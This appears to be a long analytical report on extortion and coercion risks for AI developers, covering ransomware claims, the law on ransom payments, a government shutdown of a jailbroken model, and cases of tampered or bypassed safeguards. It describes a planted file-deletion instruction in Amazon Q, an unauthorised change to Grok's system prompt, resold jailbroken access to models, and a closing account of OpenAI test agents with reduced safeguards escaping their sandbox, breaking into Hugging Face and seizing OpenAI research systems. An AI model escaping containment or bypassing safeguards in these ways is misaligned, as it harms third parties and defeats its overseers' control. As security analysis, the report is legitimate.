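In November 2026, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang called the Gentlemen listed NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, on its extortion site and started a ten-day countdown to a leak. The gang may have had nothing to leak. According to International Business Times UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang* (2026), the page contained no stolen files and no details of the systems that the gang claimed to have entered. The gang might have sent NVIDIA proof privately, or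 it might have hoped that the listing alone would worry the company or attract attention.

In an earlier attack, extortionists tried to make NVIDIA lift a restriction on its own product. In February 2022, Lapsus$ stole company files and threatened to leak them unless NVIDIA removed a limit it had built into some graphics cards to make them less useful for mining cryptocurrency. The group later also demanded that NVIDIA publish the source code of its drivers (the software that lets a computer use the card). NVIDIA confirmed the theft, and the group leaked some of the files. The limit protected the supply of cards for gamers and had nothing to do with safety, but someone could make the same kind of demand about a model's safeguards without being able to defeat them.

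### Two break-ins at OpenAI

Intruders have breached OpenAI at least twice without making any known demand. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), relaying New York Times reporting, describes a break-in early in 2023 at an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The intruder took design details of OpenAI's products, but apparently no training data, algorithms or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public, reasoning that the intruder had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners and seemed to be an individual without ties to a government.

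Some employees were more worried. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical programme manager at OpenAI, argued that a state such as China could have got in just as easily. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer commenting on the case for ITPro, warned that sophisticated intruders may leave a hidden way back into an AI company and use it to disrupt or shut down its operations. Such tampering could give an intruder a great deal of leverage. Kolochenko was describing a general risk, and nothing public suggests that this happened at OpenAI.

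The second break-in was a security test. Starting on 23 July 2026, the Hacktron researchers found a flaw connected to Discourse, forum software from an outside company, and used it to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and eventually OpenAI's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). After they reported their findings, OpenAI repaired the flaws, cancelled the affected login sessions and paid a $6,500 bounty.

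This is the best public evidence that outsiders can get deep into a leading developer's systems. But changing the code that runs, rather than just reading it, would also require getting past whatever checks OpenAI makes before it deploys new code. The test shows little about the later steps, because the researchers wanted the flaws repaired.

The bounty was small compared with what the access might have been worth to a criminal. The researchers were willing to report the flaws on OpenAI's terms anyway, but a less scrupulous finder might compare the two amounts before deciding whether to do the same.

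### Pressure on executives and their families

The group behind the Salesforce demand, which calls itself Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters, tries to make extortion unbearable for the people deciding how to respond, so that they can't weigh the company's losses calmly. Google believes that the group combines members of three older ones, including Lapsus$. It isn't known whether the same people took part in the theft from Mercor.

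In February 2026, Krebs on Security described the group's methods. Its members often get in by phoning employees and pretending to be IT staff. The company may first learn of the theft when its name appears in a public chat on the messaging service Telegram. The group then threatens executives and their families with violence, sends floods of email, and overloads the company's website. Some executives have also been targets of swatting, in which someone reports a fake bomb threat or hostage situation so that armed police rush to the target's home or office.

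At the same time, the group tells journalists and regulators how much it has stolen, so the company has to answer reporters' questions while it is still working out what happened. This could be especially effective against an AI developer, because a journalist or regulator who hears that a model's safeguards are broken will want a quick answer, and the developer may not have one yet.

Allison Nixon, a researcher at Unit 221B, advises victims to refuse at once, partly because of how the group is organised. By Nixon's account, its members feud, betray each other and continually lose control, unlike those of established Russian ransomware gangs, so a member who meant to honour a deal might not be able to make the others honour it. Nixon compares their methods to sextortion, in which someone threatens to release damaging material about a victim and promises to delete it if the victim obeys. Continued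 contact gives the extortionist more chances to frighten the victim.

Nixon also tells victims to treat the harassment and the stolen data as separate problems. The harassment will end whether or not the company pays, and nothing can make the data secret again. A company that separates them should see less reason to pay for either.

This advice is based more on Nixon's knowledge of the group than on any published count of broken promises. It also applies less well to someone with a new jailbreak, because by asking questions a company might learn something that helps it fix the flaw, even if it has decided not to pay. Given Nixon's warning, though, it should probably at least keep such contact short.

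### When paying is illegal

In most countries, paying an extortionist is not itself a crime. The legal risk usually comes from who receives the money and what the company hides. Uber is the best-known example of a company facing legal trouble over what it hid.

In November 2016, two men told Uber that they had copied data on about 57 million passengers and drivers, and demanded a six-figure payment. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug-bounty programme, which normally paid no more than $10,000. The men signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had not taken or stored any data. Uber told the public about the breach a year later, after a new chief executive had taken over.

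When the demand arrived, the US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security because of an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had recently testified in that investigation and did not tell the commission about the new theft. In October 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and actively concealing it. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025.

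Sullivan's crime was concealing the break-in, not paying the men. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the non-disclosure agreements had authorised the men's access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The court rejected this argument, which means a company can't turn a break-in into legitimate research by paying a bounty for it afterwards.

An AI developer that paid for silence about tampering or stolen weights could get into similar trouble, particularly if it then misled a regulator. The law is less clear on jailbreaks, because someone who found one through an ordinary account may not have broken into anything. Demanding money to keep it secret could still be extortion. Laws on AI safety might also require the developer to report the incident.

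US sanctions law bars Americans from paying people or groups on the sanctions list, or anyone in certain embargoed places such as North Korea. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control explained how the law applies to ransomware in an advisory that it updated in September 2021. A company can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know who was behind the demand, and so can the insurers, banks and negotiators who help it pay. A company can apply for permission to pay, but the office presumes that it will refuse. It treats a prompt and full report to law enforcement as a significant reason for leniency.

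These rules make it risky to pay an anonymous attacker. Mercor was hit in a wave of attacks on AI software, and Google's threat researchers linked one of the largest attacks in that wave to North Korean hackers, as the Center for AI Safety noted. A victim who received a demand during the wave could not safely assume it came from an ordinary criminal.

In July 2025, after a public consultation, the UK government said it intended to ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure. Other victims would have to tell the authorities before paying, and the authorities could warn them if the payment might break sanctions law. The government also planned to make victims report ransomware attacks whether or not they paid.

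The proposals needed legislation. Until it is in force, a private company in the UK may generally pay as long as it does not break the laws on sanctions or terrorist financing. The scope of a ban would depend on its definitions. Britain has counted data centres as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, so a ban might cover some companies that run AI models there. It might not cover payment for silence about a jailbreak, because no one would have locked or stolen the developer's data.

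### Cases that stay hidden

Uber kept its payment secret for a year, even though the breach exposed the data of millions of people. Prosecutions sometimes reveal how much others have paid. In September 2025, British prosecutors charged two young men with extorting at least $115 million from companies, according to Krebs on Security. The men allegedly belonged to Scattered Spider, another group that may have merged into Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters. If the charges are right, many companies paid and few had said so. Public refusals like Salesforce's are therefore a poor guide to how often companies refuse.

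Break-ins can also stay hidden. OpenAI told its staff about the theft from its forum more than a year before the public learned of it. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracked TeamPCP's campaign, Mercor was the first victim to officially confirm a breach. It did so on about 31 March, when it estimated that thousands of companies had been affected. Some of those companies may not yet have known they were affected, and others may have lost nothing of value, but one confirmation among thousands suggests that public cases are a small share of the total.

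False claims can make attacks seem more common than they are. In 2025, two groups claimed responsibility for the same break-in at the software company Red Hat. The break-in was real, but that did not establish who had the files, and a victim could have paid a group that had nothing to withhold. A group that wants attention may also list a famous company on its extortion site without having broken in. Counting entries on these sites would put NVIDIA's listing and the theft from Mercor in the same category.

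Threats against safeguards would probably be even harder to count. Mercor had to write to the experts whose personal data the intruder took, and Massachusetts published the letter. A developer threatened with a jailbreak may have lost no personal data, and in that case data breach laws would not require it to notify anyone. Investigators might find a payment if the developer gave in to a demand for money, but if it changed a policy instead, outsiders might assume it had simply changed its mind.

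## The Fable 5 shutdown and what it shows about leverage

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a disputed jailbreak, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Fable 5 stayed offline for about two and a half weeks. Nobody demanded a ransom, and the jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The government claimed legal authority for its action. But the case is the best public evidence of what a developer can lose when someone tells officials that its safeguards have failed, and a criminal could threaten to provoke the same reaction.

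### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, though a British government institute had made some progress towards one. A source close to the company, cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said that Anthropic had told the US government about the release several times in advance and that the government had not objected.

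Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 that week found a way to make it do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed what followed from interviews with people on various sides. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was handling the government's response to Mythos because cyberattacks threatened the financial system. Jassy told him the same day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

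Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that a caller at 1 p.m. Eastern Time gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that other models could produce the same results, but officials were not persuaded.

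Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than four days after its public release.

### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. It threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Americans could in principle have kept using Fable 5.

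In practice, Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its other users. Under the "deemed export" concept in US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country, so blocking users abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to check this in real time. The order took effect at once, which left no time to build one. The restriction even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A developer that had already verified its users' nationalities could have kept serving Americans and lost less, but it would have had to collect identity information from a huge number of people in advance.

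The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick cited that risk, but according to Anthropic he gave no specific details of the security concern.

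Lawyers doubted that either ground could support the order. People who use Fable 5 over the internet never see its weights or source code. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export unless the underlying technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power.

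The government could reply that access amounts to releasing the technology because it lets foreign developers copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from one. If that possibility doesn't count as releasing the technology, the possibility of distilling a model, which is harder, probably shouldn't either. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but objects to applying the restriction to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

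Opposition to the order came quickly. On 18 June, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) questioned what appeared to be a significant new use of export controls. Five days later, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). But Anthropic had complied in under five hours, before any court could have ruled, which shows that an order on weak legal ground can do much of its damage before anyone can test it.

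### What the jailbreak unlocked

According to CNAS, the administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had found the jailbreak. Officials thought it opened up parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. Anthropic called it "narrow" and "non-universal", and said on 12 June that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws.

In its account of 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This was more serious than anything in the first statement, but in Anthropic's tests all eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including the company's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese developer's Kimi K2.7. Several less capable models also found the same flaws as Fable 5.

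Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read the Amazon report and broadly agreed with Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with published flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. They got the model's help by presenting the task as ordinary defensive work, and then needed several manual steps to get a result. Neither her description nor Anthropic's supports press reports suggesting that the bypass let people find previously unknown flaws.

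Moussouris's opinion carries some weight because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report at the time, and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. But Anthropic chose who saw the report. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which Moussouris said the company wasn't paying for the assessment. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that administration officials were unimpressed and regarded the expert Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat".

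Anthropic's tests show that this use of the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new, but they are weaker evidence about what the same technique could have done on harder targets. Anthropic responds that it sets its classifiers to block many tasks that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak can unlock tasks in this margin without unlocking the dangerous ones. The company believes that all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 so far were of this kind, a claim officials had less than two days to assess.

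Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He declined to confirm whether Jassy had raised concerns, and said that the bureau left assessing models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter because no such review was required.

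This is hard to reconcile with the timing. If the evaluation came after Amazon's warning, it took a day at most. If it came earlier, it is unclear why the government let the launch go ahead. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary of their view, the department's own testers found less wrong with the original safeguards than the order implied.

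### Why officials reacted so strongly

The jailbreak happened during a long dispute between Anthropic and the federal government. In February, the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

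Relations improved in the spring, when Anthropic worked with security agencies on the first limited release of Mythos. Then the company gave access to a foreign telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Axios reported that officials responded by threatening export controls for the first time, a few weeks before the shutdown. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the firm's access without needing a threat. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, add that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

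Anthropic's response to the warning also annoyed officials. One source familiar with their thinking told Axios that the company's first position was to do nothing because the issue wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Another source, who knew the government's side, said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access.

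All this makes the case a poor guide to how the government would treat a developer it trusted. The Amazon report may only have given officials an occasion to do what some of them already wanted. But OpenAI, which had no comparable public feud with the administration, also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That request came before the launch and was much less disruptive than an order after one.

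### Amazon's part in the episode

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its cloud service sold access to Anthropic's models. The shutdown hurt both businesses, so it is hard to see what Amazon stood to gain financially. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that the concern applied to every developer's most advanced models, not just Anthropic's. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow, but thought he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration.

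Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) could not establish whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model or Amazon had decided to do so itself. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

Amazon's actions were vulnerability disclosure by the usual test, because it gave its finding to Anthropic and no report suggests that it asked for anything in return. But it involved the government when Fable 5 had been public for only two days, so Anthropic had at most two days to fix the problem. A researcher who goes to officials this quickly can seriously harm a developer without meaning to.

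### The terms of the return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the shutdown, but by Tuesday, 16 June, the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version of the model, came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who used the model, because they could approve each organisation but not each member of the public.

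The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, a date its own post confirms. Some websites gave other dates, including Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which reported that Fable 5 had returned around 18 June but later withdrew the claim. *Fable's Return and Fallout* noted that customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

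One of the two changes before Fable 5's return was the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique almost every time. Anthropic admitted that it would also catch more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that this was exactly the wrong result, because routine debugging is a large part of defending software and most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos. Moussouris also expected other American developers to make their safeguards too strict so that the government wouldn't single them out.

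The second change was a set of commitments to the government. Anthropic promised to:

- give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release;
- notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

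Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years and wrote that the commitments partly reflected this earlier work, so it is difficult to tell how much the government gained from the shutdown. The company also opened a new channel for reporting jailbreaks and began drafting a shared scale for rating their severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Anthropic has not published an estimate of the revenue it lost. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, modelled what the company would be worth 90 days after listing its shares. Its pessimistic estimate was about $627 billion during the shutdown and about $720 billion after the controls were lifted, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch judged that the pessimistic case had recovered half to three-quarters of its loss. These are one model's forecasts, not measured losses, but they suggest that investors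 had reason to fear a long shutdown much more than the short one that happened.

### A threat to tell the government

The Fable 5 case shows that a jailbreak that unlocks nothing important can still leave a developer open to coercion. Even if Anthropic was right about how little the jailbreak could do, the company lost its best product for weeks. The loss depended on what officials believed and how they reacted. An extortionist could try to exploit this by threatening to report a jailbreak, or to give it to a journalist, unless the developer pays.

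Such a threat is easy to carry out and adds little risk for the attacker. A kidnapper who kills a hostage risks a longer sentence, but reporting a flaw to the authorities is not wrong in itself; the crime is demanding money to stay silent. The attacker doesn't need to harm the public, or even to have a good jailbreak, as long as officials might take the report seriously.

The payment rule introduced earlier can show how much this leverage might be worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown would cost the developer $200 million. The chance of a shutdown is 10% if the attacker reports the jailbreak and 4% if the attacker stays silent, because someone else may report it. The attacker's silence therefore reduces the developer's expected loss by $12 million. Subtracting $4 million for the future attacks that a payment would encourage gives a maximum payment of $8 million, even though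 the jailbreak might be nearly useless to a hacker.

The ceiling falls quickly if other people know about the jailbreak. If this attacker's silence would lower the chance of a shutdown only from 10% to 9%, that silence is worth $2 million, and the developer should refuse to pay anything. At least six companies contacted officials about Fable 5 within about a day. It isn't clear how many had found a jailbreak themselves, but buying any one company's silence would probably have achieved very little.

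Officials would also be less likely to believe an anonymous criminal. They listened to Amazon because it is a major cloud provider with its own security researchers, and its chief executive could speak directly to the Treasury secretary. But extortion gangs already contact journalists and regulators to pressure their victims, and a journalist who could reproduce a jailbreak would not need to trust the person who sent it.

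The episode included only some of the steps of coercion. Amazon got past a safeguard, at least in a limited way, and proved this to the developer. The public then saw how the developer and the government responded, and the consequences. Nobody used the finding to demand money, so the case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have paid or whether an extortionist would have kept quiet afterwards.

The government made a demand and had the power to enforce it. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was effectively a licensing system. This pressure is different from extortion, even if the order turns out to have been unlawful, but it matters here because an outsider may be able to trigger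 it.

### Whether the threat would work again

A similar threat would probably be weaker next time. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and has promised to begin deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. Officials have seen how much disruption an order can cause over a jailbreak whose importance experts dispute. Anthropic also released a newer version, Fable 5.1, to the public on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) without another shutdown. But this is weak evidence, because there is no public sign that anyone took a comparable report to officials.

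A fix would have to come very quickly, since only about a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter. The models returned 18 days later, and it isn't public how much of that time was spent building the classifier and how much negotiating. A developer could respond faster by sending all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model while investigating. That might have satisfied the officials who wanted Anthropic to pause access. But it would still disrupt legitimate work, and an attacker who could trigger the switch at will would keep some leverage.

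Reviewing a reported jailbreak can help only if it is done before officials act. Anthropic had its main argument, that other models could do the same thing, on the day of the order, and it made no difference. CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for reproducing reported jailbreaks and testing them on other companies' models before the government chose a response. This would probably have helped with the Amazon report, since Anthropic needed only that comparison to make its case. But the framework in the president's June order is voluntary, and when a congressman asked about the bureau's policies, Kessler replied that more regulation did not mean more national security. The bureau appears free to send another letter just as quickly. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that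 the company told investors similar actions could happen again.

Even a fast and fair review would weaken only some threats. An attacker would lose leverage if the review showed that the jailbreak was minor, but if the government found it serious, the threat would become more believable. Fixing one technique is also only a partial defence, because an attacker may find another. Moussouris argues that the behaviour in the Amazon report can't really be removed without making the model worse at defensive work.

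A developer can do more to protect itself by reporting the jailbreak first. If Anthropic keeps its promise to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, an extortionist could not use the threat of disclosing one as leverage. But the promise is voluntary and depends on what Anthropic considers significant. Keeping it also means giving officials the same kind of information that led to the shutdown in June. If the government responds to the first few reports with more emergency orders, developers will have a reason to stop reporting jailbreaks, and extortionists will regain that leverage.

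## Deployed models whose safeguards were altered, bypassed or lowered

The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline may have unlocked almost nothing. In other cases, people secretly changed the instructions of AI products that the public was using, or sold access to models with their limits removed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. These cases are evidence about how people gain the ability to defeat safeguards, which is the first step of coercion, and about how quickly companies notice and fix the problem. No public report describes anyone in these cases making a demand on the developer, so they don't show whether a demand would have worked.

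### The unauthorised change to Grok

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up the discredited claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. According to a company statement quoted by IT-Online, someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on the social network X, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic.

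Whoever changed Grok's prompt got around xAI's review process for prompt changes, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that the change took effect in the early hours of 14 May and that xAI published its explanation on 16 May. The change therefore presumably lasted two days at most. xAI gave no motive. It also didn't disclose who was responsible or how they had done it, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

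Afterwards, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, promised extra checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. This was the second time in about three months that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change, after Grok briefly censored certain sources in February. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders comment on each official change, but they can't easily confirm that Grok is running the published prompt.

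As far as is publicly known, the change did not affect Grok's refusal training or any classifiers. Someone who can add a political instruction to a system prompt can presumably also delete safety instructions from it, but that would remove only one weak safeguard. The change was visible to anyone reading Grok's replies, which gave xAI an immediate reason to look for it. An extortionist with the same access would have wanted to keep that access hidden, and would then have had to prove to xAI that they had it without losing it.

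### The malicious instruction in Amazon Q

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant that programmers can add to their code editor as an extension. In July 2025, an outsider planted an instruction in the extension for the assistant to delete users' files. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025).

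Amazon's cloud division, AWS, traced the failure to an access token with overly broad permissions in the system that builds the extension (*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code*, 2025). The intruder used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the next release automatically included it. Amazon also failed to catch the added code before shipping that release.

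The intruder first submitted code on 13 July, and Amazon publicly released the version containing the malicious instruction on 17 July. Amazon learned of the problem on 23 July, when outside researchers reported it, and released a clean version the next day, according to *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025).

The code did no known damage. AWS found that a syntax error had kept it from running and that no customer's systems had changed. According to CyberInsider, the intruder claimed that the goal was to expose "AI security theater". *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) also described the act as a warning. It isn't clear whether the syntax error was deliberate.

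AWS replaced the credentials, deleted the code and withdrew the altered version. But it could not remove the copies people had already installed, and had to ask them to update. Tampering with software on customers' machines is therefore potentially more useful to an extortionist than tampering with a hosted model, because a developer can restore a hosted model for everyone at once but must wait for customers to update installed software.

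### Stolen accounts and Storm-2139

People who sell stolen access to AI models do it for money rather than attention. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network, which the company calls Storm-2139, that collected customers' exposed login credentials from public sources. Its members used the credentials to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, then resold the access with instructions for making content that the services prohibit. Buyers often used it to make sexual images, including nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities.

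Some members of the network wrote the tools, others adapted and sold them, often at several levels of service and price, and customers used them to make the images. Customers could buy access to a model without its limits even if they didn't know how to bypass the safeguards themselves.

The first failure was on the customers' side, where credentials were exposed. Microsoft adds that the group "altered the capabilities of these services", but doesn't explain how. If members changed settings inside the customers' accounts, the case falls between bypass and tampering.

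Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court order let it seize a website the network depended on. By late February 2025, it had named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators. Microsoft has not said how long the network operated before the company noticed it.

The lawsuit led several suspected members to email Microsoft's lawyers and blame other members. One sender claimed that a single service had more than 3,500 users and that the operation might have stolen millions from Azure, but may have wanted to damage a rival, and Microsoft didn't confirm the figures. Other people in the network's channels posted the lawyers' names, personal information and photographs. Extortion gangs harass executives in similar ways, but Microsoft didn't report any accompanying demand.

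### Kriminal and the market in jailbroken access

Kriminal is a subscription chatbot that advertises to criminals. It claims to have no limits and not to be a jailbroken version of another company's model. But in August 2026, SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm ThreatDown had found that Kriminal mostly sends its customers' questions to Grok, with standing instructions to ignore Grok's limits, and sells them the answers.

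ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the code of Kriminal's website lists xAI as the main supplier for all its chats, and that the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4 when the researchers asked. SecureWorld treats these as two independent methods that agree, but the code is much better evidence because, as ThreatDown warns, the operators could make the chatbot give any answer they liked. The code lists versions of Grok 3, not Grok 4, so the supplier is better established than the version. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude, but it doesn't show how Kriminal got access to it, and the chatbot did not confirm the link.

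Kriminal's paid plans cost from $12.99 to $99 a month. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security firm Acalvio, told SecureWorld that criminals can now buy "frontier-level" abilities for less than the price of a streaming subscription. This is probably an exaggeration. Apart from Claude, whose version is unknown, the models named in the code were well behind the best available in August 2026.

Kriminal is typical of its market. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) found that most "criminal AI" is a jailbroken mainstream model, ordinary access resold at a higher price, or a scam. Criminals rarely build their own models. In February 2025, someone on the criminal forum BreachForums was already offering a tool built on jailbroken Grok, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* (2025).

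These sellers compete with free products. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, ThreatDown counted 6,644 models that their publishers label as having no guardrails. People downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. Many of those people were surely not criminals, and one person can download many models, but the count shows how easy these models are to get. A free model also runs on the criminal's own computer, where no company keeps a record of its use. Jailbroken access to a hosted model is worth paying for only if that model is noticeably better or more convenient.

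Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that attackers mainly use AI to speed up routine work, such as writing phishing messages, and have adopted fully autonomous hacking less than expected. Many buyers may therefore not need the most capable model, so the market for jailbreaks of that model might be small, though its few customers could be dangerous.

### Claims to have unlocked Fable 5

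Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that hackers regularly use forums to discuss which models are best and trade jailbreaks, and that sellers on underground markets offer what they describe as jailbroken frontier models. Claims on such forums to have unlocked Fable 5 are unproven. Sellers often lie about their products, and a buyer may not be able to tell which model is answering. Even an honest seller with a real Fable 5 account could wrongly believe they had unlocked the model, because an older Claude model usually takes over when the classifiers flag a request.

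A convincing test would have to show the service repeatedly completing dangerous tasks that weaker models can't do. The jailbreak behind the June shutdown didn't meet that standard in Anthropic's tests. In July 2026, ThreatDown predicted that models as capable as Mythos would probably reach criminal markets within six months, which implies that the firm didn't think they were there yet. The forecast also comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks.

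### OpenAI's test and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that, to measure the models' full abilities, it ran them with fewer refusals and without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The models also lacked the system prompts and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI's products use. OpenAI relied on an isolated test environment to contain them.

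The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on these tasks got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find solutions.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (processes that handle users' datasets), according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code collections. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. The agents also used a few accounts on other services and later took control of part of OpenAI's research systems.

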